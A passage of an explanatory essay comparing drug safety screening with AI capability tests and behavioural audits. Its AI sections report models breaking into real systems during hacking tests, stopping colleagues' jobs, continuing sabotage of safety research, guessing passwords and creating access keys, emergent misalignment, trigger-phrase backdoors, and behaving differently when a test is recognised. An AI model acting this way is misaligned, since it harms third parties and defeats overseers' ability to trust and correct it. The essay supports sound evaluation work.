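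For most other targets, the meaning of a hit depends much more on the drug, including whether it reaches the organ concerned, whether it activates or blocks the protein, and how ill the patients are. A rule for all drugs would be hard to write, but regulators ask for extra tests in some cases. For example, companies must test drugs that act on the brain against targets associated with abuse.

Even hERG blocking is an imperfect predictor of the arrhythmia. The blood pressure drug verapamil blocks hERG at concentrations close to those in patients but rarely causes the arrhythmia, because it also blocks a calcium channel, which offsets the effect. Krzykwa, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an approach for evaluating the cardiotoxic potential of botanicals*, argue more generally that tests of single targets can miss a compound's broader effects.

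### The ergot drugs that damaged heart valves

Ergot is a fungus that grows on rye and other cereals. Chemists have modified its alkaloids to make many drugs, including pergolide and cabergoline. Doctors prescribed both for Parkinson's disease because they activate dopamine receptors, which makes up for some of the dopamine that patients lack. Unfortunately, both also activate the serotonin receptor 5-HT2B.

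The 5-HT2B receptor occurs in heart valves, among many other places. *Structure, Function, and Pharmaceutical Ligands of 5-Hydroxytryptamine 2B Receptor* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how activating it makes valve cells multiply and produce too much of the material that surrounds and supports them. The valve becomes too thick and stiff to close properly, so blood leaks backwards (regurgitation), and in severe cases the heart fails.

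Researchers first isolated the gene for the 5-HT2B receptor in 1992, from rats, when pergolide was already on sale. No company could have included the receptor in a screening panel before then, and for several years afterwards nobody knew that drugs acting on it could damage heart valves. The first clear warning came from fenfluramine, a synthetic slimming drug. In 1997 doctors reported valve disease in 24 women who had taken it with another appetite suppressant, and it left the US market that year. In 2000 two research groups traced the damage to 5-HT2B. It was mainly caused by norfenfluramine, which the body makes from fenfluramine and which activates the receptor much more strongly. Screening fenfluramine alone could therefore have underestimated the danger.

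Once researchers had made this connection, a company could have checked any of its drugs with a routine laboratory test. But pergolide stayed on sale. In 2002, doctors reported valve disease in three patients taking it, and two larger studies appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in January 2007.

Renzo Zanettini and colleagues in Italy used echocardiography, ultrasound imaging of the heart, to examine 155 patients with Parkinson's disease and 90 people without it. They found moderate to severe valve regurgitation in 23.4 per cent of the patients on pergolide and 28.6 per cent of those on cabergoline, compared with 5.6 per cent of the people without Parkinson's. None of the 42 patients on dopamine drugs unrelated to ergot had it, which suggested that the two ergot-derived drugs, not the disease, were the cause.

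In the other study, René Schade and colleagues searched the medical records of 11,417 British patients who had received Parkinson's drugs. They found 31 with newly diagnosed regurgitation and compared them with similar patients without it. The estimated rate of regurgitation was 7.1 times as high among people currently taking pergolide as among those not taking such drugs, and 4.9 times as high with cabergoline. These estimates are imprecise because only six of the 31 patients were taking pergolide and another six cabergoline. For pergolide, the plausible range was 2.3 to 22.3 times. But the two studies reached similar results by different methods, and a known mechanism could explain them. Pergolide left the US market within months.

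A similar failure in France lasted even longer. Benfluorex, a relative of fenfluramine that the body also converts to norfenfluramine, had been on sale since 1976 for overweight people with diabetes, and about 300,000 patients a year were taking it. In *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, Frachon, Etienne and colleagues (2010) studied patients at a hospital in Brest with leaking mitral valves. Of 27 patients whose leak was otherwise unexplained, 19 had taken benfluorex, compared with three of 54 patients whose leak had a known cause. Those three had all started the drug after their diagnosis. The French authorities withdrew benfluorex in November 2009, twelve years after fenfluramine was withdrawn and nine years after researchers identified the receptor.

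The 5-HT2B receptor was on the 44-target list by 2012, and Wang and colleagues report that, before approval, companies must now evaluate drug candidates that might activate it. These checks exist because patients were harmed. The damage developed slowly, which made it harder for doctors to connect it with the drug.

A drug that hits 5-HT2B in a screen may still be usable. Bromocriptine, another ergot derivative, activates the receptor only partially. Clausen, Rørth and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence of heart valve disease in women*, followed 3,035 Danish women who had taken it, mostly in their thirties when they started. Within ten years 0.34 per cent had developed valve disease, against 0.29 per cent of similar women who had not taken it. This is reassuring about short courses but much weaker evidence about long use, because only 603 of the women collected five or more prescriptions. Doctors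 still use cabergoline, at lower doses than in Parkinson's disease, for benign pituitary tumours that make too much of the hormone prolactin. Vilar, Abucham and colleagues (2018), in *Controversial issues in the management of hyperprolactinemia and prolactinomas*, prefer it to bromocriptine because it works better and patients tolerate it better. Clausen and colleagues note that current guidance recommends heart scans for patients taking cabergoline. Researchers are also developing some compounds that block 5-HT2B, rather than activate it, as treatments.

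### Choosing what goes on the list

The 44-target list was a sensible summary of what four companies knew in 2012. To see how it had affected later practice, Maciag and Karamyan went through 3,849 articles in two pharmacology and chemistry journals and found 85 in which researchers had tested a new compound against at least 30 targets. Excluding kinases, which they counted separately, enzymes made up only 11 per cent of the targets tested, and 19 of the studies (22 per cent) included none. By comparison, enzymes make up 31 per cent of the intended targets of FDA-approved small-molecule drugs.

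Researchers tested 131 enzymes across the 85 studies, but the six they tested most often were the six on the 2012 list. Eurofins did close to 70 per cent of the screening. Maciag and Karamyan suspect that companies test these six largely because they come with the standard package. Only about a third of the studies included angiotensin-converting enzyme, although blocking it can cause angioedema, a dangerous swelling of the face and throat.

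The gap is real, but how much harm it causes is harder to judge. Maciag and Karamyan, who study enzymes themselves, counted tests rather than injuries that a better panel would have prevented. Some of the enzymes they want to add are rarely hit. In two earlier surveys, the hit rates for HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block, were 1 and 0 per cent. Their case is stronger for phosphodiesterase 10, which has been linked to sleepiness and muscle spasms and had hit rates of 17 and 6 per cent.

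Liu and colleagues at Johnson & Johnson propose using human genetics to choose which proteins to test compounds against, because a person born with an altered protein can show what might happen if a drug interfered with it. They combined seven genetic databases with two on drugs and their uses, and used language-processing software to match each protein to medical conditions. After scoring the evidence, they kept 11,713 proteins linked to problems in 22 organ systems and called this set the "safetyome". To choose a core panel of 500, they also considered how similar each gene is across species and how concentrated its protein is in particular tissues. They also made more than 3,000 smaller panels, each covering one condition, for investigating specific side effects.

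This method can find targets whose dangers no drug has yet revealed. Of the 11,713 proteins, 9,308 were identified from genetics alone. When the team checked the smaller panels against another database, the conditions were an exact match 55.5 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 91 per cent for heart disorders and about 20 per cent for infections. The other database may share sources with the first nine, so this was not a fully independent test. The team has not tested the panels in the laboratory.

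The full list covers more than half of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes, so it does little to narrow the search. It also does not record whether activating or blocking a protein causes the problem, or how much of a drug would reach it. Liu and colleagues link the 5-HT2B receptor mainly to the nervous system and psychiatric disorders, not the heart, so someone relying on that main association might not have looked for harm to the heart.

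Testing a compound against more proteins reduces the risk of missing an off-target effect but does not remove it. A clean result means that the compound had little effect on the listed proteins under the test conditions. It cannot show that the compound is safe. Similarly, a behavioural audit of an AI model cannot rule out conduct that none of its scenarios would bring out.

### Why mixtures are harder to screen

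All of this assumes a single compound, but a botanical extract contains many, most of them very dilute. Suppose a harmful compound with an IC50 of 1 micromolar and a molecular weight of 300 makes up 1 per cent of an extract. If a laboratory tests the extract at 10 micrograms per millilitre, the compound is present at only 0.33 micromolar and produces an effect of about 25 per cent. This is below the cut-off, although the same compound would produce an effect of 91 per cent in the usual test of a pure compound. The safety margin is also hard to calculate, because each ingredient enters and leaves the body at its own rate and the extract therefore has no single blood level.

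Hubbard, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *Using Tox21 High-Throughput Screening Assays*, tried out automated tests on 90 samples of supplements and their ingredients. The tests came from Tox21, a US government programme that screens thousands of chemicals on human cells. The team measured 20 kinds of effect, such as DNA damage, cell death and hormone activity. Turmeric was active in 10 of the 20 on average, and its four samples behaved almost identically. Milk thistle was less consistent: one sample was active in four tests and the other five in none.

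Comfrey root and ginkgo extracts did very little in the Tox21 tests, which is worrying because there is evidence that both can be toxic and cause cancer. Comfrey contains pyrrolizidine alkaloids, which damage DNA after the body converts them into more reactive chemicals. The cells in these tests have a limited ability to do this, which may be why comfrey looked harmless. Isolated ingredients were usually more active than the extracts they came from. Hubbard and colleagues had not measured how much of each ingredient the extracts contained, so they could not tell whether an ingredient was too dilute to have an effect or whether others had counteracted it.

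### Compounds that look active everywhere

Positive results can also mislead, because some compounds interfere with the tests themselves. Chemists call these pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. Curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, is the best-known natural example. It glows under the light that many tests use to produce their signal, reacts with many different proteins, and can clump into particles that trap proteins. It also breaks down within minutes in some laboratory solutions, so a test may be measuring its breakdown products instead. Curcumin has looked promising against many diseases in the laboratory, but when Kathryn Nelson and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017, they found no successful double-blind, placebo-controlled trial.

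To catch interference, laboratories can measure whether the compound gives a signal when the target is absent, repeat the experiment with a different type of signal, or add a little detergent to break up clumps. Hubbard and colleagues marked results as inconclusive if they might come from interference. Curcumin was still active in at least 8 of the 20 tests, and quercetin, a compound found in ginkgo and many foods, in 14. Some of this activity is probably real, because a chemical that reacts with many proteins can stress a cell. But it is weak evidence of which organ the compound might harm, or at what dose. Discarding every compound with a suspicious structure would also be a mistake, because some approved drugs contain the same chemical groups.

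### Testing the tests on known poisons

The Botanical Safety Consortium is running tests on 16 plants, many with well-known effects, to find out which tests work on whole extracts. Aconite and oleander, for example, are heart poisons, while Asian ginseng should have little effect.

Krzykwa and colleagues describe a heart-safety battery that combines a safety panel, including hERG and 5-HT2B, with tests on beating human heart cells grown from stem cells. Electrodes record the cells' rhythm, dyes track their voltage and calcium, a flexible membrane shows how strongly they contract, and another test measures their oxygen use. Because many channels and receptors work together in a beating cell, it can reveal a problem even if nobody has guessed the target. However, these cells resemble fetal heart cells more than adult ones, and a short experiment might not reveal slow valve damage.

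The consortium's group on harm to fertility and unborn children uses a panel of 83 tests, with the usual 50 per cent cut-off. Mahony, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *A screening strategy for identifying the developmental and reproductive toxicity potential*, acknowledge that the panel leaves out the vitamin D receptor, because no binding test was available, and misses harm from substances the body makes out of an ingredient. They are therefore adding tests on zebrafish embryos and tiny worms. In earlier work on about 1,000 chemicals, these animals predicted harm to development in mammals with a balanced accuracy of only about 45 to 53 per cent. The figure for rats and rabbits was only 58 per cent when researchers used one to predict results in the other. Positive results in the fish or worms were more reliable than negative ones, so these tests are better for flagging possible harm than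 for ruling it out.

The consortium's early results are mixed but encouraging. Mitchell and colleagues report that Aristolochia, the plant that caused the Belgian kidney poisonings, tested positive in all four tests for genetic damage, as expected. Comfrey gave a weaker result than expected in one of the tests, possibly because the extract contained too little of the harmful alkaloids. Ginseng had little effect on heart cells. Green tea, which Krzykwa and colleagues did not expect to affect the heart, weakened the cells' contractions and, at high concentrations, stopped the cells from beating in step.

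The green tea result may reflect the concentration tested more than the tea itself. Mitchell and colleagues note that many extracts affected heart cells only at high concentrations, and nobody knows whether the relevant ingredients reach such levels in people. The consortium has started to estimate this with computer models of 103 ingredients from 13 plants. In a pilot study, it gave lower priority to an ingredient if the model predicted that the gut would absorb less than 30 per cent of it. This is a first step towards a safety margin for mixtures, but different programs often give different predictions of what the body turns an ingredient into.

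Using plants with known effects is the obvious way to check a battery of tests, since researchers need to know the right answer to judge the results, but it also makes those results look more general than they are. Aristolochia damages DNA, and toxicologists already had good tests for DNA damage. A battery that detects Aristolochia's toxicity may still miss a plant that causes harm in a way nobody has thought to test for.

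## Testing AI models for unplanned abilities and behaviour

AI developers use two kinds of test that correspond roughly to a drug company's safety panel. Ability tests give the model tasks related to a particular danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, and measure how well it does them. A behavioural audit puts the model in many simulated situations and scores how it behaves. Developers need both because a model may be able to break into computers but almost never try, or may deceive users without having any dangerous skill. These tests share a panel's blind spots and have two problems that a panel does not. A model's score depends on how much effort the tester lets it put in, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

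### Ability tests

Ability tests start from harms that people have already named. Anthropic's main tests cover chemical and biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. The company has set two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold, and three weeks later it judged the same of Claude Opus 5.5.

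For the higher threshold, the company relies partly on trials with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Participants used the model on one of two hard problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of the threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed it, and doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The complaint about scores is fair, because a developer without a fixed cut-off can decide after each trial that the result was too low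 to count. Pharmacologists fix their 50 per cent cut-off before they run a panel.

Outside organisations run some of the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release. It found that the model performed substantially better than Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

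An ability test can also reveal behaviour that nobody was testing for. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a common type of hacking exercise, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A score that recorded only whether the model found the data would not have shown this.

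### How Anthropic audited Mythos Preview

Behavioural audits deliberately look for unplanned behaviour. For its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic prepared about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Some covered users trying to misuse the model, and others gave it a chance to misbehave unprompted. The rest included routine work and open-ended situations meant to elicit surprising behaviour.

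A second AI model, the investigator, built a situation around each description. It could write the system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results. It could also write replies in the tested model's name, to see whether the model would continue bad behaviour already in the conversation. The investigator could rewind or restart at any point, so a single session might contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then read the session and scored the tested model on several dozen dimensions, including deceiving users, flattering them, using tools recklessly and refusing harmless requests.

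Anthropic ran every scenario twice, for a total of about 2,300 sessions. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards acted as investigator and judge in one set, and Mythos Preview filled both roles in the other. A model examining itself may favour itself, but Anthropic had found Mythos Preview much better than earlier models at drawing out worrying behaviour. The company checked whether the choice of investigator changed how Mythos Preview compared with earlier models. It found no dimension on which Mythos Preview was significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better under the other.

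That makes a large bias unlikely, though two Claude models could still overlook the same things. Anthropic partly addressed this by running Petri, a smaller public version of the audit, with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over 362 sessions per model, an early version of Mythos Preview consistently ranked at or near the top on the safety measures.

An audit is less standardised than a safety panel. A laboratory gives every compound the same 44 tests, whereas an investigator model follows up whatever looks promising. This helps it find problems that the scenario's author did not foresee, but it also makes the sessions vary.

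The final version of Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 on almost every safety measure, and its rates of deception and cooperation with misuse fell by more than half. Yet Anthropic's staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents while using the model, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked it to stop one test job, for example, it shut down all the similar jobs that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic audited the model regularly during training but did not learn from the audits how serious such behaviour could be, because the investigator struggled to imitate long working sessions on networked computers. The 24-hour review before staff began using the model also missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic attributes the added risk mainly to the model's greater ability and the new uses that came with it, since its general conduct had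 improved.

Anthropic then extended the audit. The investigator could now give the model real tools on isolated computers, and some scenarios continued real sessions that had gone wrong. Anthropic notes that when tests reuse old failures, a new model that behaves equally badly in different situations would look safer than it is. Drug companies have the same problem with panels built from past injuries.

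### What changed in later audits

By September 2026 the audit had nearly doubled in size. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions from roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions. It also added measures of whether a model tries to escape the isolated computer it is working on, and whether it takes dangerous actions after deciding that its surroundings are not real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in a batch that this scan had missed, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.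 These incidents were a good reason to test whether models cause harm when convinced that they are in a simulation. In the new audit, Mythos 5.1 was much less likely to do so than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also ran about 720 sessions with its public safeguards switched on. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but passes some blocked requests to older models. It scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 did alone, because the older models answered some requests that the newer model would have refused. Testing only the main model would not have shown this, just as testing an isolated ingredient does not show what a whole extract does.

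The September report acknowledges that the audit has few scenarios involving several AI agents or very long tasks. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the report with the company's internal discussions. The review called the draft accurate but noted that the list of blind spots omitted some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions, which it called a permanent limit of behavioural testing.

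### Emergent misalignment

The clearest off-target effect of AI training so far is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in February 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 examples of a user asking for help with code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. All the examples were about programming. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another AI model grade the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Some proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave the user dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o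 gave no such answers. The rate was about 6 per cent on a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, so the eight selected questions made the effect look larger than it was in general.

The effect varied between models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in the original study it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Even so, the Qwen model's rate on the eight questions was only around 5 per cent. The *Nature* paper reports rates of up to about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1.

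Two control experiments narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code was not enough to produce the effect, and it mattered that the assistant was giving it to someone who had not asked for it. Researchers have since looked inside models for an explanation, as the next section on mechanisms describes.

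Models trained on only 500 different examples, repeated to make up the same amount of training, became much less misaligned than those trained on all 6,000. In another experiment, the team trained a model on examples that contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent, so an audit that didn't use the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

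Other groups have reproduced the effect with different training material. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI produced it with wrong advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. The effect is therefore not specific to computer code or to one company's models.

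These experiments used deliberately bad training data, but developers can also reward bad behaviour by accident. Anthropic found that some of the computer tasks it used to train Mythos 5.1 began at a login screen but supplied no password. The training had rewarded the model for guessing common passwords, and sometimes for creating new access keys to get past the screen. In tests on other computer tasks without this fault, the model tried to guess login details every time and attempted more serious workarounds in about 20 per cent of runs. Every other Claude model tested also guessed every time, so these figures do not show how much the faulty tasks contributed. Anthropic removed the tasks from later training.

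Pharmacologists can start looking for a drug's off-target effects among proteins closely related to its target. Nobody has a similar way to predict where unplanned behaviour will appear in an AI model, and it would have been hard to guess that questions about ruling the world were a sensible test for a model trained to write code. Developers and customers who fine-tune a model for one purpose should therefore repeat a broad audit afterwards, even if the new training looks narrow.

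### Effort as a kind of dose

Toxicologists usually give animals much higher doses than people will take, because a harm that does not appear at the normal dose may appear at a higher one. The nearest equivalent in an ability test is to let the model write more, try more often or use better tools. Testers usually measure how much a model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22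 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects the model would have done better with more tokens.

A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the 30 per cent figure precisely, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success for any ability that works only some of the time.

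Failures need even more careful interpretation. Mythos Preview could not complete another AISI simulation, centred on computers that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary office network that preceded those computers, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. A clean result for valproic acid at the standard screening concentration is similarly inconclusive.

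Testers can also make the test situation more provocative instead of putting more effort into the search. An outside group checked whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases in ordinary tests. The group then had it continue sessions in which sabotage had already begun. Anthropic reports that an early version continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later version in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Like a very high dose in drug testing, this situation may never arise in normal use, but it revealed a difference between the models that did not appear in the milder tests.

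The comparison with dose is limited because a very high dose can harm animals in ways no patient will experience, whereas anyone willing to pay for 100 million tokens can use an ability that requires them. If the price falls, more people can afford the ability, so a developer cannot rely on cost as a lasting safety margin. However, a test can be easier than real life. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

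### Models that recognise a test

The most serious flaw in the comparison with drug screening is that a model may recognise a test (evaluation awareness) and behave better or worse as a result.

Models sometimes write in their answers or reasoning that they may be in a test. To detect such awareness when its model Mythos Preview did not write it down, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. The company first removed sessions whose instructions mentioned testing. It then applied the tool at the start of each reply and had another model look for descriptions such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". About 29 per cent of conversations contained unstated awareness of this kind.

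The figure depends heavily on whether one counts replies or sessions. Only 7.6 per cent of individual replies showed awareness of being tested, stated or unstated, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. But more than half of full sessions contained some awareness, perhaps partly because some sessions ended with an open discussion of the test. As a check, Anthropic applied the tool to 465 transcripts of its staff's real coding work and found signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies. So the tool does not flag awareness indiscriminately, although ordinary coding is also much less dramatic than many audit scenarios.

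Anthropic next tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of similar prompts, one about an AI agent that realises it is in a test and one about an agent that does not. The difference between the recordings gave them a pattern for test awareness. They found similar patterns for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. They then ran audits while suppressing each pattern about as strongly as they could without garbling the output. As a control, they also suppressed unrelated patterns.

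With these patterns suppressed, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no session scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. These results are fairly reassuring, but they come from an early version of Mythos Preview. The suppression may also have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, in which case the full effect would be larger.

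Anthropic considers the 29 per cent rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a "reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". The audit is still useful, since most conversations showed no sign of evaluation awareness. But awareness was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown, acting alone when the stakes are high, and stumbling on wrongdoing, which are some of the situations an audit most needs to get right. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on these scenarios. The outside group that tested for sabotage found none, but warned that evaluation awareness substantially limits what this finding can show.

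On several measures, later models have shown more awareness of being tested. Anthropic described the rate of this awareness in Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as significant, and said the model did not always state it. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models. The measures do not always agree. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic's own tests showed more stated awareness in that model than in its recent predecessors, while Petri showed the opposite. Anthropic believed its own tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

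The highest recent figure, 43 per cent of audit transcripts, comes from the report on Mythos 5.2. The blogger cheema (2026) quotes it in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, along with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures count only transcripts in which awareness of being evaluated seemed to influence a particular choice, so they are not comparable with the earlier 29 per cent. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

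In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it seemed likely to be revealing, and calls the result very tentative. The experiment also shows only how the models behave when they are told about a test, not when they suspect one.

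There is also evidence that tests can exaggerate a model's danger. When Anthropic examined worrying transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model internally treated its surroundings as fake and went along with a harmful request. Such a model might refuse a real request. But a model can also be wrong about what is fake, as the four break-ins showed. And when AISI replayed its own incident with Mythos 5, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

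A model that recognises an ability test might also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. Anthropic had a grader model read 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking biology and hacking tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. The check was light and relied on what the model wrote and did. A drug cannot deliberately underperform in a test, so pharmacologists have no established method for AI evaluators to borrow.

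### Lessons from safety panels

Evaluators can still copy some practices from drug screening, such as recording why each test is included. Without that record, a test can stay in use merely out of habit, as may have happened with some of the enzyme tests on the 2012 panel. AI tests need more frequent review because they go out of date. Human proteins change little over decades, but AISI expects that networks without defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Anthropic already treats one test of political influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because scores seem to have reached their ceiling. With the original reason on record, evaluators can see when a test no longer serves its purpose and design a harder one.

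Developers should also add a test after every surprise. Regulators did so within months for heparin, but pergolide stayed on sale for years after the first warnings. Anthropic has been closer to the heparin example, since it added its measures of escape attempts soon after the break-ins came to light. Developers have to keep such tests separate from training, because a good score may show only that the model has learned the scenarios it was trained on. Anthropic says its evaluations do not reuse the prompts or detailed scenario designs from training, except where it states otherwise.

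Reporting what a test did not cover is harder for AI developers than for drug companies. Drug companies can publish a list of 44 test proteins without affecting how the next compound binds to them. Anthropic keeps most of its audit scenarios private because future models could be trained on published ones and learn to recognise the tests. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the coverage. A developer could instead publish the number of scenarios and the rate of evaluation awareness for each category, and let independent evaluators read the full list in confidence.

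## Finding the mechanism behind an effect

A safety panel or a behavioural audit records effects without explaining them. An explanation can help predict what will happen under untested conditions. Pharmacologists have several methods for finding a drug's unknown target, and interpretability researchers are developing comparable ones for AI models. Both groups can now produce long lists of candidate causes, but showing which ones matter is harder. AI researchers have an advantage because they can strengthen or suppress a candidate inside a model and see whether the behaviour changes.

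### Four ways to find a target

The most direct method uses the compound itself to capture the proteins it binds. Chemists attach a small tag to the compound and give this chemical probe to living cells. They then break the cells open, use the tag to pull out the compound with any proteins stuck to it, and identify those proteins by mass spectrometry. *Label-free target identification using in-gel fluorescence difference via thermal stability shift* points out that even a slight change may abolish a compound's activity, so the tag can stop it from working. Some natural products have no suitable place for a tag, according to *Target identification of natural medicine with chemical proteomics approach*. A probe can also lose proteins that bind weakly and pick up others unrelated to the drug's effect.

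A second method needs no tag. Most proteins unfold and clump together when heated, but they often withstand higher temperatures when a compound is bound to them. Researchers heat samples with and without the compound, measure how much of each protein stays dissolved, and look for proteins whose melting point has shifted. *Label-Free Target Discovery Strategy for Natural Active Products* reports that this method identified nucleolin, a target that earlier methods had missed, as a protein bound by the plant compound oridonin. By binding it, oridonin stops tumour cells from making ribosomes, which they need to build proteins. The method works only if binding changes a protein's stability, as *Chemoproteomics, A Broad Avenue to Target Deconvolution* explains, so it misses any target whose melting point stays the same. A related technique, which uses protein-cutting enzymes instead of heat, works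 poorly on scarce proteins, according to *Natural Products for Drug Discovery in the 21st Century*.

Geneticists can also look for a drug's target by exposing a large population of microbes to a lethal dose, growing the survivors and looking for mutations they share. In 1991 researchers in Basel did this with yeast and rapamycin, a compound from a soil bacterium, and found mutations in three genes. One gene codes for a protein that rapamycin has to bind first. The other two code for the proteins it then disables, now called TOR, for "target of rapamycin". The method can mislead when the mutation affects a pump that expels the drug or a system that repairs the damage. It may also find nothing if the drug attacks so many proteins that no single mutation protects the cell.

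The last method compares a compound's effects on cells with those of known drugs. The US National Cancer Institute tests compounds on 60 lines of human tumour cells and records which lines each compound harms most. In 1991 researchers noticed that halichondrin B, from a sea sponge, produced a pattern much like that of drugs acting on tubulin, the building block of microtubules. Laboratory tests confirmed that halichondrin B also acts on tubulin, and doctors now use a derivative, eribulin, to treat breast cancer. A match suggests a type of mechanism but does not prove it, and a compound that works in an entirely new way will not match any known drug.

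### Artemisinin's 124 proteins

Chemists have long known that iron breaks a bond between two oxygen atoms in artemisinin, producing highly reactive fragments that attach to proteins, but they did not know which proteins mattered. In *Haem-activated promiscuous targeting of artemisinin in Plasmodium falciparum*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) made a tagged version of artemisinin and confirmed that it killed malaria parasites as well as the original. They gave it to live parasites for four hours, at a concentration that patients can reach, and pulled out the 124 parasite proteins it had attached to. A control without the drug yielded none. Other researchers had already used or proposed 33 of the 124 as targets for malaria drugs.

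The list of 124 proteins does not show which ones the parasite dies without. *Artemisinin-Based Antimalarial Drug Therapy* compares it with two lists from another group, one of 49 proteins for artemisinin and one of 62 for a related compound. Only 19 proteins appear on all three, which suggests that much of the binding is somewhat random. The list is also incomplete. It lacks TCTP, a protein that earlier work had identified as a target and that bound the drug in the team's own separate test. The experiment could not detect proteins that artemisinin attaches to without forming a permanent bond. In 2023 chemists reported a probe designed to detect these proteins, according to *Uncovering the Mechanism of Action of Antiprotozoal Agents*.

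Studying resistant parasites did not identify the drug's target either. Their mutations, in a gene called Kelch13, help the parasite cope with damaged proteins and prolong the early "ring" stage of its life in a red blood cell. Mutations in two of artemisinin's known targets showed no link with resistance. This makes sense if the drug damages many proteins at once, since a parasite would need to change many of them to escape.

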